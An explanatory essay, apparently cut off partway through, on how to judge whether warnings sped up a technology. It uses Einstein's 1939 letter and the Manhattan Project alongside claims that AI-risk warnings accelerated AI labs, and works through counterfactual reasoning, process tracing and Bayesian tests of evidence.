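# Judging whether warnings caused faster development of a technology

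## What it means for a warning to speed up a technology

People who warn about a dangerous technology sometimes get credit or blame for its arrival. The best-known case is the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that recent work on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs of a new type, and within six years the United States had built one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), calls the letter vital and says it "led to the establishment of the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that produced the bomb.

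A similar but newer claim concerns artificial intelligence. Since the early 2000s, a loose community of writers and researchers has argued, in public and in private, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Here, "AI-risk warnings" means these arguments. Oliver Habryka had spent almost a decade building infrastructure for that community when he wrote, in Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), that it had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of the leading AI laboratories, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wrote that the community had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

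### The terms

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had given the warning. This comparison is hard to make without first defining a few terms.

A *warning* is a statement that someone may build a technology and that it may do great harm, made in order to reduce or prepare for that danger. Einstein gave such a warning in his letter to Roosevelt, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, when he wrote that one atomic bomb, carried by boat into a port, might destroy the port and some of the land around it. Habryka's sentence is broader, because it credits a whole community, which supplies employees, introductions and technical research as well as warnings. He suspects, for instance, that research on training AI models from human feedback removed an obstacle to selling them. If he is right, that is an effect of the community's research,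 not of its warnings. Elsewhere in the same document, he does make the narrower charge that talk about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) has made more people excited about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human mind can, and keen to race towards it.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different, for example that the United States would have had an atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 even without Einstein's letter. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) comes close to asserting this in *A bomb without Einstein?*, though he also calls the question a bit silly, because history is a chaotic system and nobody can remove one variable and know the result. His objection is stronger against detailed alternative histories than against asking the question at all, since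 "led to" is ambiguous without it. Saying that the letter led to the bomb could mean only that it was one of the events that ended in the bomb, which a historian can trace through documents. Saying that the letter sped up the bomb means, further, that the bomb would have come later, or never, without it.

The *baseline* is the course of development one should expect without the warning. For Einstein's letter the baseline still contains the discovery of fission, the war in Europe and the British research on a bomb, since none of these depended on the letter. *Acceleration* is then a subtraction:

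acceleration = date of the milestone on the baseline − actual date of the milestone

The first test of an atomic bomb took place in July 1945. If it would have taken place in July 1946 without the warning, the acceleration is twelve months. If it would have taken place in July 1945 anyway, the acceleration is zero, even if many important people read the warning. A negative number means that the warning caused a delay. Archives record only the actual date, so nearly all the uncertainty in an estimate of acceleration comes from the baseline, which is the date the milestone would have been reached without the warning. The acceleration also depends on which milestone is measured. A warning could cause a company to be founded three years earlier without bringing forward its first important product.

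A *rival driver* is a technical, commercial or military cause that pushes the technology forward independently of the warning. One such driver of the American bomb was the conclusion of British scientists in 1941 that a bomb would be much easier to build than American scientists had supposed. Each driver's independence needs checking, because a cause that looks separate from the warning may be partly an effect of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are racing each other towards stock-market listings, as the Hindustan Times reported in *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. This looks like an independent commercial driver, but if AI-risk warnings led to the creation of the two companies, the race is partly an effect of those warnings. Counting it as a rival driver assumes that the warnings had no such role.

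A *demonstration* is proof, by use or test, that the technology works. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, for example, governments no longer had to rely on physicists' claims that a fission bomb was possible. Warnings and demonstrations both draw attention to a technology, so it is easy to mistake the effects of a demonstration for those of a warning.

The *gross effect* of a warning is how much it sped up the technology, and its *net effect* is the gross effect minus any delay it also caused. If a warning sped up development by ten months by prompting a government to act, but delayed it by four months by making scientists more cautious, the gross effect is ten months and the net effect is six. The distinction matters because people who are frightened of a technology often try more than one remedy. Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped Einstein draft his letter to Roosevelt,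 campaigned in early 1939 to keep fission research secret, which would have slowed it, but by August he was asking the American government to support it.

### Four questions that run together

Arguments about whether a warning sped up a technology tend to confuse four questions: whether the warning influenced anyone, whether it started a programme, whether it brought the result forward, and whether giving it was a mistake. Answering yes to one settles little about the others.

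Roosevelt heard the warning about the atomic bomb and set up an advisory committee on uranium, so the answer to the first question is plainly yes, and the answer to the second is yes in a modest sense. The third question remains open because, as Wellerstein points out, a fission programme that mostly produced reports was different from one that produced bombs. By early 1941 the committee had decided that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon.

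Testimony has the same limits. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI for some twenty years, "got many of us interested in AGI" and had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else (the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced the post). The first remark is good evidence of influence, since Altman knows what interested him. The second is a claim about the baseline, and Altman has no special knowledge of how AGI would have developed without Yudkowsky.

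Whether a warning was a mistake is a separate question from whether it sped up the technology. According to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Einstein called his 1939 letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life. His reason was that the Germans had failed to build a bomb, and if he had known they would fail, he would have done nothing for the American one. This is a judgement about what he knew in 1939 and has no bearing on how many months the letter saved. Even if the letter saved a year, he could have been right to sign it given what he believed.

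The same split appears in the argument about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, quoted Habryka's passage and agreed with him about the movement's influence, which Cowen called remarkable. But he gave it "a different valence", offering congratulations where Habryka had expressed dismay. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, wrote in 2026 that people who wanted to slow AI down had "only accelerated it", which answers both the third and fourth questions. Habryka was more careful. When he says that he feels "quite uncertain", he seems to mean about whether the world would be better without the three laboratories. His next sentence, about the effect on timelines, is more confident.

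The following sections address the first three questions. Answering the fourth requires judging what the warner could have known and how good or bad the outcome was, and evidence about dates doesn't show either of these.

### Why the order of events proves little

The fact that a technology was developed after a warning is weak evidence that the warning sped it up. Einstein warned about an atomic bomb before anyone built one, and Yudkowsky and others warned about AI before today's AI laboratories were founded. But people usually issue serious warnings about a technology when it starts to look feasible, which is also when other people start trying to build it. The discovery that makes it look feasible can be a *common cause* of the warnings and the development, meaning that it produces both, whether or not either affects the other. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because low pressure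 causes both.

Fission (the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron strikes it) is one of the clearest historical examples. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Germany at the end of 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what was happening. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Meitner and Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr just before he left for the United States, and he landed in New York on 16 January 1939. According to a chronology from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Bohr's companion Léon Rosenfeld told John Wheeler at Princeton, Wheeler took the news to the department's journal club, and it soon reached Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Szilard, who had long thought about chain reactions, began his campaign for secrecy. Fermi and two colleagues at Columbia University began measuring how many neutrons fission produces. On 26 January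 Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington. Edward Teller, who would drive Szilard to see Einstein that summer, was in the audience.

Within days, the same piece of news led one person to warn about the technology and another to work on developing it. By August, the warning and the development work had become hard to separate. The case in Einstein's letter rested on four months of work by Frédéric Joliot in France and by Fermi and Szilard in America, and Szilard was also one of the men behind the letter. Fermi's experiments would have happened without it.

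The discovery of fission, the common cause, was itself close to inevitable. Wellerstein thinks that if the Germans had kept it to themselves, somebody else would probably have made the discovery soon, and he names groups in France and at Berkeley that were doing experiments of the same kind. He also quotes Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, who wrote soon after the war that the Americans would have found fission "within a few weeks" because Philip Abelson had been about to do so. Lawrence was arguing against secrecy in basic science, though, so he had a reason to make the interval short.

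The discovery of fission caused both Einstein's letter and the work on the bomb, and the letter may also have sped up that work. The sequence of events would look the same either way. To determine whether it did, we need evidence about something that reached the people building the bomb through the letter and could not have reached them through the physics.

AI fits the pattern less neatly, because some of the warnings are too old to have been prompted by recent breakthroughs. Yudkowsky made his early arguments when nothing remotely like today's systems existed, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) documents that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013. Altman published a warning about superhuman machines ten months before OpenAI was founded,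 according to the NonZero Newsletter. Alexander uses the dates to rebut the charge that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. The fear Amodei voiced in 2013 was not a marketing plan for a company he had not yet founded, but the dates do not show that this fear caused him to found it.

There are also reasons to distrust the sequence even here. The builders' line of work is older than the warnings. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls talking to Geoffrey Hinton about neural networks, the approach that eventually won, for an article that appeared in the winter of 1984. Progress in AI also gives the warners an audience. As Cowen puts it, "No progress, no real interest in safety issues."

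When widespread attention to warnings coincides with fast development, the development may have caused the attention. Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek article relaying the Washington Post, describes a 2022 talk about AI systems killing people by Evan Hubinger, then at a little-known non-profit. It attracted almost no notice. In September 2026 he said something similar online and drew tens of millions of views. In between, AI agents had reached milestones in mathematics and broken into companies' servers. Hubinger had also become a team leader at Anthropic, so better AI was not the only reason for his larger audience, though that job probably wouldn't have existed without the progress in AI.

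### The science, in brief

When a uranium nucleus splits, its two fragments repel each other electrically and fly apart, and their motion carries about four-fifths of the energy released. The nucleus also emits two or three neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction grows exponentially. If the number of splits doubles with each generation, a kilogram of uranium splits in about eighty generations, which take roughly a millionth of a second.

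The difficulty in building a bomb is obtaining the material. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which does sustain one. A bomb needs either *enriched uranium*, which has a far higher share of uranium-235, or *plutonium*, an element that hardly occurs in nature. Enrichment is laborious because the two kinds of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. A plant has to exploit that difference repeatedly, and it must process at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, so producing it requires building reactors and then chemically extracting the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

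Both routes required huge industrial plants, and the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on them, so a warning that sped up the bomb must somehow have sped up the building of those plants. Little of this industrial work was apparent in August 1939. Einstein's letter described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium and, as the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* notes, said the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. A bomb turned out to need tens of kilograms of enriched uranium or a few kilograms of plutonium.

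*Deep learning*, the method behind today's leading AI systems, also combines an easily acquired idea with an expensive ingredient. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer through connections of adjustable strength. Programmers train the network on examples rather than writing rules for the task. They show it an example, measure its error, calculate how each connection contributed, and adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the network's abilities lie in the pattern of its connections. Hinton already held this view in the 1980s, when the main alternative was to have computers manipulate symbols according to formal rules.

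The neural networks of the 1980s were too small. A network's performance improves fairly predictably as its builders enlarge it, give it more data and use more computation to train it, which is called *scaling*. Each further improvement of about the same proportion requires multiplying the computation. In a retrospective on its first ten years, OpenAI lists several results from 2017, including a system that played a video game and one that learned from human preferences, and says it knew then that it had to scale each of them up with "massive computational power". From then on, progress depended heavily on computing hardware and on someone willing to pay for it. Anyone who claims that warnings sped up deep learning therefore has to explain how they made the hardware, the money or the decision to scale arrive sooner.

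## Choosing what to compare with

Without Einstein's letter, Szilard might have given up, or another physicist might have written to Roosevelt a few months later. Each possibility gives a different baseline. To test whether the letter sped up the bomb, one has to choose what to remove from the past, what to put in its place, and which outcome to measure.

### Three choices

The actual history can be compared with one that lacks a single letter, all of one author's warnings, or everyone's warnings. Without Einstein's letter, Szilard could still have approached the government under his own name, so removing the letter changes less than removing all of Szilard's warnings. Removing Szilard himself changes more, because he was also doing experiments on chain reactions. A comparison meant to judge the effect of his warnings should therefore keep his experiments.

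Judging a warning's effect requires deciding what would have happened without it. People usually assume, without saying so, that there would have been no warning at all, which tends to make the actual warning look as important as possible. If an equally persuasive letter would have arrived four months later, Einstein's letter brought the government's response forward by only about four months. The alternative could also be a differently worded letter, for instance one that asked Roosevelt to back Szilard's earlier campaign for secrecy instead of research. Comparing the real letter with that one isolates the effect of what it requested, whereas a comparison with no warning also includes the effect of raising the alarm.

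The outcome could be the first government funding, the start of a crash programme (one that puts finishing early ahead of cost and other uses of scarce resources), or the first working device. The *start shift* is how much earlier a programme began because of the warning, and the *finish shift* is how much earlier it reached its milestone because of the warning.

With all three choices made, the vague claim that the letter sped up the bomb might become:

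> If Einstein had not written to Roosevelt in August 1939, and nobody else had warned the president about uranium until the summer of 1940, the first test of an American atomic bomb would have taken place at least six months after July 1945.

The summer of 1940 and the six months are only illustrations, but they are specific enough for a critic to dispute. She can argue that somebody else would have reached Roosevelt by Christmas 1939, or that a late start would have caused a delay of two months rather than six. Replacing "the first test of an American atomic bomb" with "the first meeting of a government committee on uranium" would make the claim much easier to defend but much less interesting.

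Small differences in the wording of a counterfactual can matter a great deal. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2015) imagines a world in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Austria-Hungary's response would depend on whether the assassin never fired, fired and missed, or missed the archduke and killed his wife. "No war" could mean no world war or no war between Austria and Serbia either, and it could cover that summer or the next several years. But Levy recommends only a moderate amount of detail, because every added detail makes the imagined history less likely.

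### Why an imagined history can count as a test

Even a precise claim of this kind is about something that never happened. James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) argues that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can look for similar real cases that lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. The paper bases this on the *degrees of freedom*, which is the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. If the result is negative, the data cannot support any conclusion about causes. With one case, the American bomb, and one possible cause, the letter, the result is minus one. The only remedy is to add real or imagined cases, and any real case will differ from the American one in many ways besides the warning.

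Fearon says that a claim about an imagined case, which can't supply a correlation, gets its support from general principles we have independent reason to believe and from facts about the period. For Einstein's letter, one such principle might be that governments rarely spend heavily on a weapon that their advisers expect to arrive too late. A relevant fact is that in early 1941 the uranium committee doubted that a bomb would arrive soon. Someone could accept both without having a view about the letter.

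Comparing two causes requires imagining more than one alternative history, which people who rank causes rarely do. To show that the letter mattered more than the British research of 1941, they would have to imagine one world with the letter but not the research and another with the research but not the letter, then argue that the bomb would have come sooner in the first.

Fearon also discusses a puzzle that goes back to Pascal, who suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have been so infatuated with her and history would have gone differently. Even if the First World War would then not have happened, it seems wrong to call her nose a cause of the war. Fearon suggests, among other things, that a cause should also have made the outcome substantially more likely. Her nose made that war no more likely than countless other things that could have followed. This matters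 for warnings because one can trace almost any project back to some chance meeting without which it would have gone differently. A letter that asks a president to support uranium research is a better candidate for a cause, since such letters make research more likely.

### The historians' objection

Many historians reject counterfactuals. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen, and E. H. Carr called counterfactuals a parlour game. In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasted Carr with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who recognised that any causal claim about the past assumes something about what would have happened if the cause had been different.

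In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow sides with Fogel and points out that Carr did not follow his own advice. Carr insisted that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. More broadly, Lebow argues that ordinary history also depends on inference, so it differs from counterfactual history only in degree. He and Janice Gross Stein spent years on a book about Cold War crises and searched archives in four countries, but they still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their key decisions.

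Some counterfactuals have better evidence than that. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated Britain's losses in the First World War. Winter used pre-war life-insurance data to project how many people in each age group would have died between 1914 and 1918 without the war, then compared this with how many did die. The calculation for acceleration has the same form. Winter's baseline was good because peacetime death rates change slowly and insurers had recorded them for years. Nobody has a comparable table of how long countries take to build their first atomic bomb, so a baseline for the bomb will be much rougher.

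Lebow also distinguishes "plausible-world" counterfactuals, which need only changes that could easily have happened, from "miracle" counterfactuals, which need changes that could not. He counts a twentieth century without nuclear weapons as a miracle, because one would have to rewrite a century of science and politics. But he adds that plausible changes might have altered when nuclear weapons arrived. This is encouraging for studying acceleration, which is a question about timing.

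Carr also complained that people choose the imagined history that suits them, and this objection is harder to answer. Levy calls such histories "counterfactuals of convenience". Lebow cites Niall Ferguson, who argued that Germany might have averted the First World War by building a larger army but did not consider that France and Russia might have enlarged theirs in response. Someone judging a warning can just as easily assume that everyone else would have stayed quiet, if they want to blame it, or that many others would soon have given the same warning, if they want to defend it.

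### Rules for a fair comparison

Fearon's main safeguard is *cotenability*, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A change to the past is cotenable with the rest of an argument if everything else the argument relies on could still have been true had the change occurred. Fearon illustrates this with a dispute about 1914. Stephen Van Evera argued that a general war would have been much less likely if European leaders had not believed that striking first gave them a great advantage. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies might have been unable to protect their allies, which could have led to war in a different way. If Sagan is right, removing the belief would also have changed other things about 1914.

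Whether we can remove a warning and hold the rest of history fixed (cotenability) depends on why nobody gave the warning. If Szilard had fallen ill in the summer of 1939 and the letter had never been written, the physics, the war and the other physicists would all have stayed the same. If nobody had written it because physicists didn't believe a bomb was possible, they would probably also have done less work on chain reactions, so the bomb would have come later for reasons unrelated to the letter. Comparing actual history with this second scenario would credit the letter with the effects of the physicists' belief that a bomb was possible.

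Cotenability is different from inevitability. Fearon argues that an event can be inevitable and still have effects, so he rejects the philosopher Jon Elster's earlier argument that it makes no sense to imagine away something that was bound to happen. Once the news of fission was out, for example, some physicist was very likely to alert some government, but one can still ask what difference the alert made. If a warning was bound to come, though, a later warning is a more realistic substitute than permanent silence.

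In 1996 Tetlock and Aaron Belkin put cotenability into a set of six criteria, which Levy summarises:

- *Clarity.* State exactly what changes, what follows from it and how the first leads to the second.
- *Cotenability.* The assumptions that link the change to the result must be consistent with the change and with one another.
- *Minimal rewrite.* Alter as few established historical facts as possible.
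- *Consistency with theory.* Each step should follow from well-established generalisations about how people, governments or economies behave.
- *Consistency with statistics.* Each step should also fit known statistical patterns, where any exist.
- *Projectability.* The generalisations must make predictions about new cases that somebody can check, so that they aren't excuses invented for this one.

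Levy adopts most of this but thinks the demand for statistics is too strict, because international politics has few well-established statistical laws. He would accept other evidence, including documents that record what leaders planned to do in various circumstances. It seems necessary to accept such evidence for warnings about technology too, since there have been few of them and nobody has good statistics on their effects.

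Levy himself emphasizes small changes, and says the best ones were likely beforehand. Franz Ferdinand's survival is a good example because the plot to kill him was more likely to fail than to succeed. For Levy, imagining that leaders took an option they had neglected is a small change if they overlooked it because a message accidentally failed to get through, but a large one if they passed it over because they thought it would cost too much. By this standard, a letter getting lost on its way to the White House is a small change, while Roosevelt starting a crash programme in 1939 is a large one, because someone would have to explain why he was willing to pay for it.

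Levy also prefers short-run predictions, because every extra step is another chance for something unexpected to happen. Lebow makes the same point with a deliberately absurd chain, which starts with Mozart living to sixty-five and ends with neither world war taking place. Even in a sensible chain, five steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before, have only about a 33 per cent chance of all holding. The outcome may be more likely than that, since it could happen in some other way, but the argument no longer gives much reason to expect it. Roosevelt's committee followed the letter within months, while the first test came almost six years after it. We can therefore be fairly confident that the letter affected the committee but quite unsure whether it affected the date of the test.

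History can also return to its old course after a change. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, on the Vietcong attack at Pleiku in 1965, which some people thought had caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. Bundy said that Pleikus were like streetcars, and "if you miss one, another will come along shortly". The equivalent question for Einstein's letter is whether another event would soon have led Roosevelt to the same decision.

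Finally, Levy wants investigators to test rival counterfactuals explicitly against each other, rather than describe one believable world without the letter. In one version the physicists give up after failing to reach Roosevelt, and in another they turn to the army or the navy. The investigator should describe both and ask which better fits how these people behaved at other times when officials disappointed them. She should also be prepared to find that the outcome stays the same. Levy's example is Frank Harvey's study of a world in which Al Gore won the American presidential election in 2000. Getting to that world requires changing only a few disputed ballots in Florida, and Harvey concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq as well.

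### One letter or a whole body of warnings

These rules favour claims about a single letter. Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for particular decisions than for large causes such as nationalism, because leaders often considered several options, and we can imagine them choosing a different one without changing much else. Levy gives the example of a Soviet Union that was democratic by 1945. Whatever made it democratic would have changed so many other things that we couldn't tell whether democracy itself would have prevented the Cold War.

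Removing a whole body of warnings from history is more like imagining a democratic Soviet Union than like removing one letter, because it requires many other changes. To remove every warning about an atomic bomb between 1939 and 1941, one would have to change what many physicists in several countries believed or were willing to say. Some of them worked on fission partly because they were afraid that Germany would get a bomb first. It is hard to imagine them keeping quiet for two years unless they were less afraid, in which case they might have worked less hard. Each further change needs its own justification, and the range of possible dates for the first test widens as the number of changes grows. This problem is severe for an imagined history without AI-risk warnings, which has to leave out some two decades of argument by many people.

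Assessing the warnings one at a time and adding up the results can badly understate their combined effect. Suppose three physicists each send a letter, and any one of the letters would have been enough to make the government act. Removing any single letter changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero, but removing all three might delay the programme by a year. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Levy quotes, complained that a major counterfactual "will change too much, and a minor one too little" to explain what happened. Levy correctly replies that some small events have had enormous consequences, but this doesn't help when several warnings could each have been enough.

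This trade-off seems unavoidable, but an analyst can compare what happened with cases where progressively more warnings are removed: first one letter, then everything by one author, then all the warnings. Each stage needs a separate estimate with its own range of uncertainty. The estimated acceleration might be close to zero for one letter and between zero and two years for all the warnings. Both results are informative, but it would be a mistake to report the larger effect with the confidence that applies only to the estimate for one letter.

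### How experts judge alternatives

The rules still leave a lot to judgement, and the people best qualified to judge already have theories about the period and know how it ended. Lebow cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's finding that once people know an outcome, they have trouble remembering that they were ever unsure of it. Experts thought peace between Egypt and Israel was improbable before it happened, but afterwards they often described it as nearly inevitable.

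*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports two studies of how professional observers of world politics judge "close calls", meaning claims that history nearly went another way. In the first, experts rejected close calls that undermined their preferred way of explaining the past. In the second, they embraced close calls that protected it, for instance by suggesting that a failed prediction had almost come true. Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a high need for simple and settled explanations. So the same expert might accept one close call and reject another, depending on which supports their theory.

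*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow 2017, first published in 2001) used both correlational studies and experiments to examine how experts judge what-ifs. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain a whole class of events, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence prevents war between great powers. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that the outcomes it explained had nearly turned out differently. According to Lebow, the experts with the most faith in theories were also the most likely to argue that other events would have returned history to its original course. These findings are correlations, and people who see little chance in history may be drawn to covering laws in the first place. Either way, an expert's judgment of a what-if partly reflects the theory he already held.

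The experiments concerned the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Lebow described an early version in his 2000 article. One group of foreign-policy experts judged how inevitable the outcome had been. A second group answered the same questions after seeing three points where the crisis might have gone differently. A third group saw the same points and three arguments for why each was plausible. The more the experimenters spelled out the alternatives, the less inevitable the experts thought the outcome had been.

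Another experiment varied only the question. The experimenters asked experts when some form of peaceful resolution became inevitable, and also when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. These are logically the same question, because the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently. But the experts saw more room for a different outcome when they considered the second version. Lebow, who was writing about a manuscript, gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

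Spelling out the alternatives counteracts hindsight, but it isn't always a good idea for experts to do so, because a vivid description makes an event seem more likely whether or not there is any evidence for it. Lebow cites an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people read possible life stories of patients after therapy. These readers later rated the events in the stories as more likely than other people did, even when the experimenters had told everyone that the stories were entirely hypothetical. Lebow acknowledges that the method uses one bias to reduce another, and nothing guarantees that the two cancel out.

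It therefore helps to ask about inevitability and about alternatives separately, and then check whether the answers agree. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that, without Einstein's letter, the first American test would still have taken place by the end of 1945. On another day, without looking at that answer, she estimates the alternatives one by one, giving 25 per cent to a first test in 1946, 20 per cent to one in 1947 or later, and 10 per cent to no American test at all. The four possibilities cover every case and exclude one another, so her estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 125.

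She could scale all the percentages down in proportion, which would reduce the 70 per cent to 56, but it would be better to go back to her reasons. If the 25 per cent for 1946 rests on a particular delay that the documents make likely, she was probably too sure of 1945. If it rests mainly on how easily she could picture the delay, she should lower the 25 per cent instead.

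## Testing the record of who decided and why

The reliability of an estimate like this historian's depends on the evidence behind it. For the American bomb, much of that evidence is in government minutes, contracts and letters that historians can now read. *Process tracing* uses such records to test a causal claim within a single case. The investigator lists the steps that must have occurred if the claim is true, then looks for evidence that each one occurred and for evidence that people took it for some other reason.

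If a warning caused a programme, at least five things must have happened:

1. *Received.* The warning reached someone who could act on it.
2. *Believed.* That person took the danger seriously.
3. *Acted on.* They made a decision because of it.
4. *Funded.* Somebody supplied money and materials for the work.
5. *Continued.* The work went on and contributed to the programme that reached the milestone.

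A researcher who checks the early steps may easily assume the last one without checking it, because a uranium committee in 1939 and a bomb in 1945 seem to belong to a single chain of events.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Stephen Van Evera, the political scientist whose argument about 1914 Fearon used to explain cotenability, described four tests of a claim in his 1997 guide to research methods. The tests differ in how likely we are to find the evidence if the claim is true and how likely we are to find it if the claim is false.

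A *hoop test* looks for evidence that almost certainly exists if the claim is true, but may well exist even if it is false. For example, if Einstein's letter prompted Roosevelt to form a committee, Roosevelt must have learned of the letter before he formed it. Failing this test counts strongly against a claim, but passing it does not show that the claim is true.

A *smoking gun* is evidence that we would rarely find if the claim were false, such as a diary entry in which Roosevelt gave the letter as his reason. Not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim, because most decisions leave no such entry.

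A *doubly decisive* test combines the two. Suppose Roosevelt had always written down his true reason for forming a committee, and all his notes survived. The note on the uranium committee would then be enough to confirm or rule out a proposed reason. Historians rarely have records this complete and reliable.

Most evidence is a *straw in the wind*, meaning that it is only slightly more likely under one explanation than under the other. An example would be a friend's remark that the president often talked about Einstein that autumn.

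The tests are special cases of a rule from probability theory, Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probabilities below are invented to show how the tests differ.

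| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, passing the hoop test nearly doubles the odds that the claim is true, and failing it divides them by ten. The last column applies only if someone has searched the places where the evidence would be.

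### From Einstein's cottage to the Uranium Committee

Einstein's letter grew out of a plan to keep uranium away from Germany. In July 1939 the Hungarian physicists Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Einstein's summer cottage on Long Island. They hoped he would write to the Queen Mother of Belgium, because the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium. According to Not Even Past, a history website, Einstein had never thought of a chain reaction and agreed to write to a Belgian minister instead. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt and offered to take him a letter. After several more drafts, Einstein signed the longer of two versions, dated 2 August. Sachs had it by 15 August but did not see the president until 11 October, nearly six weeks after Germany invaded Poland.

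Roosevelt mostly heard Sachs's own words that day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Sachs gave his own summary, which covered nuclear power and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt then called in his aide and told him that this required action. F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history published by the US Department of Energy, describes two meetings. At the first, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, and Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. If Gosling is right, the letter might have achieved nothing without a persistent friend to argue for it.

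The evidence that Roosevelt acted because of this approach is better. On 19 October he wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium. The reply is nearly conclusive, because Roosevelt would have had little reason to tell Einstein about the committee if he had formed it for other reasons.

An earlier attempt to interest the government provides a useful comparison. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the government's own account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, published in August 1945. He says that George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy in March 1939 and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives. The Navy only expressed interest and asked Columbia to keep it informed. (Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, writes that Fermi's visit also secured some funds, which is hard to square with Smyth's account.) Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt himself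 already knew that fission might be exploitable. So the news about fission had produced no committee in seven months, and one met ten days after Sachs first saw the president. The comparison isn't clean, because the war in Europe had started between the two approaches and Fermi had been cautious with the Navy, but it suggests that the way Einstein and Sachs presented the news made a difference.

The Uranium Committee consisted of Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It met on 21 October with several physicists, including Szilard, Wigner and Teller. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and mentioned atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities.

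Government funding for uranium research was small at first and came slowly. Smyth finds the first transfer, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, in a memorandum of 20 February 1940. By November, Columbia had spent only about $3,200 of it. That month Columbia received a $40,000 contract for research on a chain reaction in uranium and graphite, and a year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects, together worth about $300,000. Over the same period it approved several million dollars for one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

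*How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* (Tillman, 2014) gives an account of the first grant based on a talk by Szilard's biographer William Lanouette. In this account, when the promised money failed to arrive, Szilard proposed letting a journal publish his article on how to produce a chain reaction, Einstein helped him convey the threat, and the government then paid. But Ruzza dates Einstein's follow-up letters to March and April 1940, and Briggs had reported the $6,000 in February. A cause must come before its effect, so the story fails a hoop test as an explanation of that grant. The threat may still have helped bring about the committee's next meeting, on 28 April, or the larger contract that autumn.

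### Where the trail weakens

Roosevelt received the letter's warning, apparently believed it, and in response formed a committee and gave it a little money. It is much less clear that the committee's work led to the decision to build a bomb.

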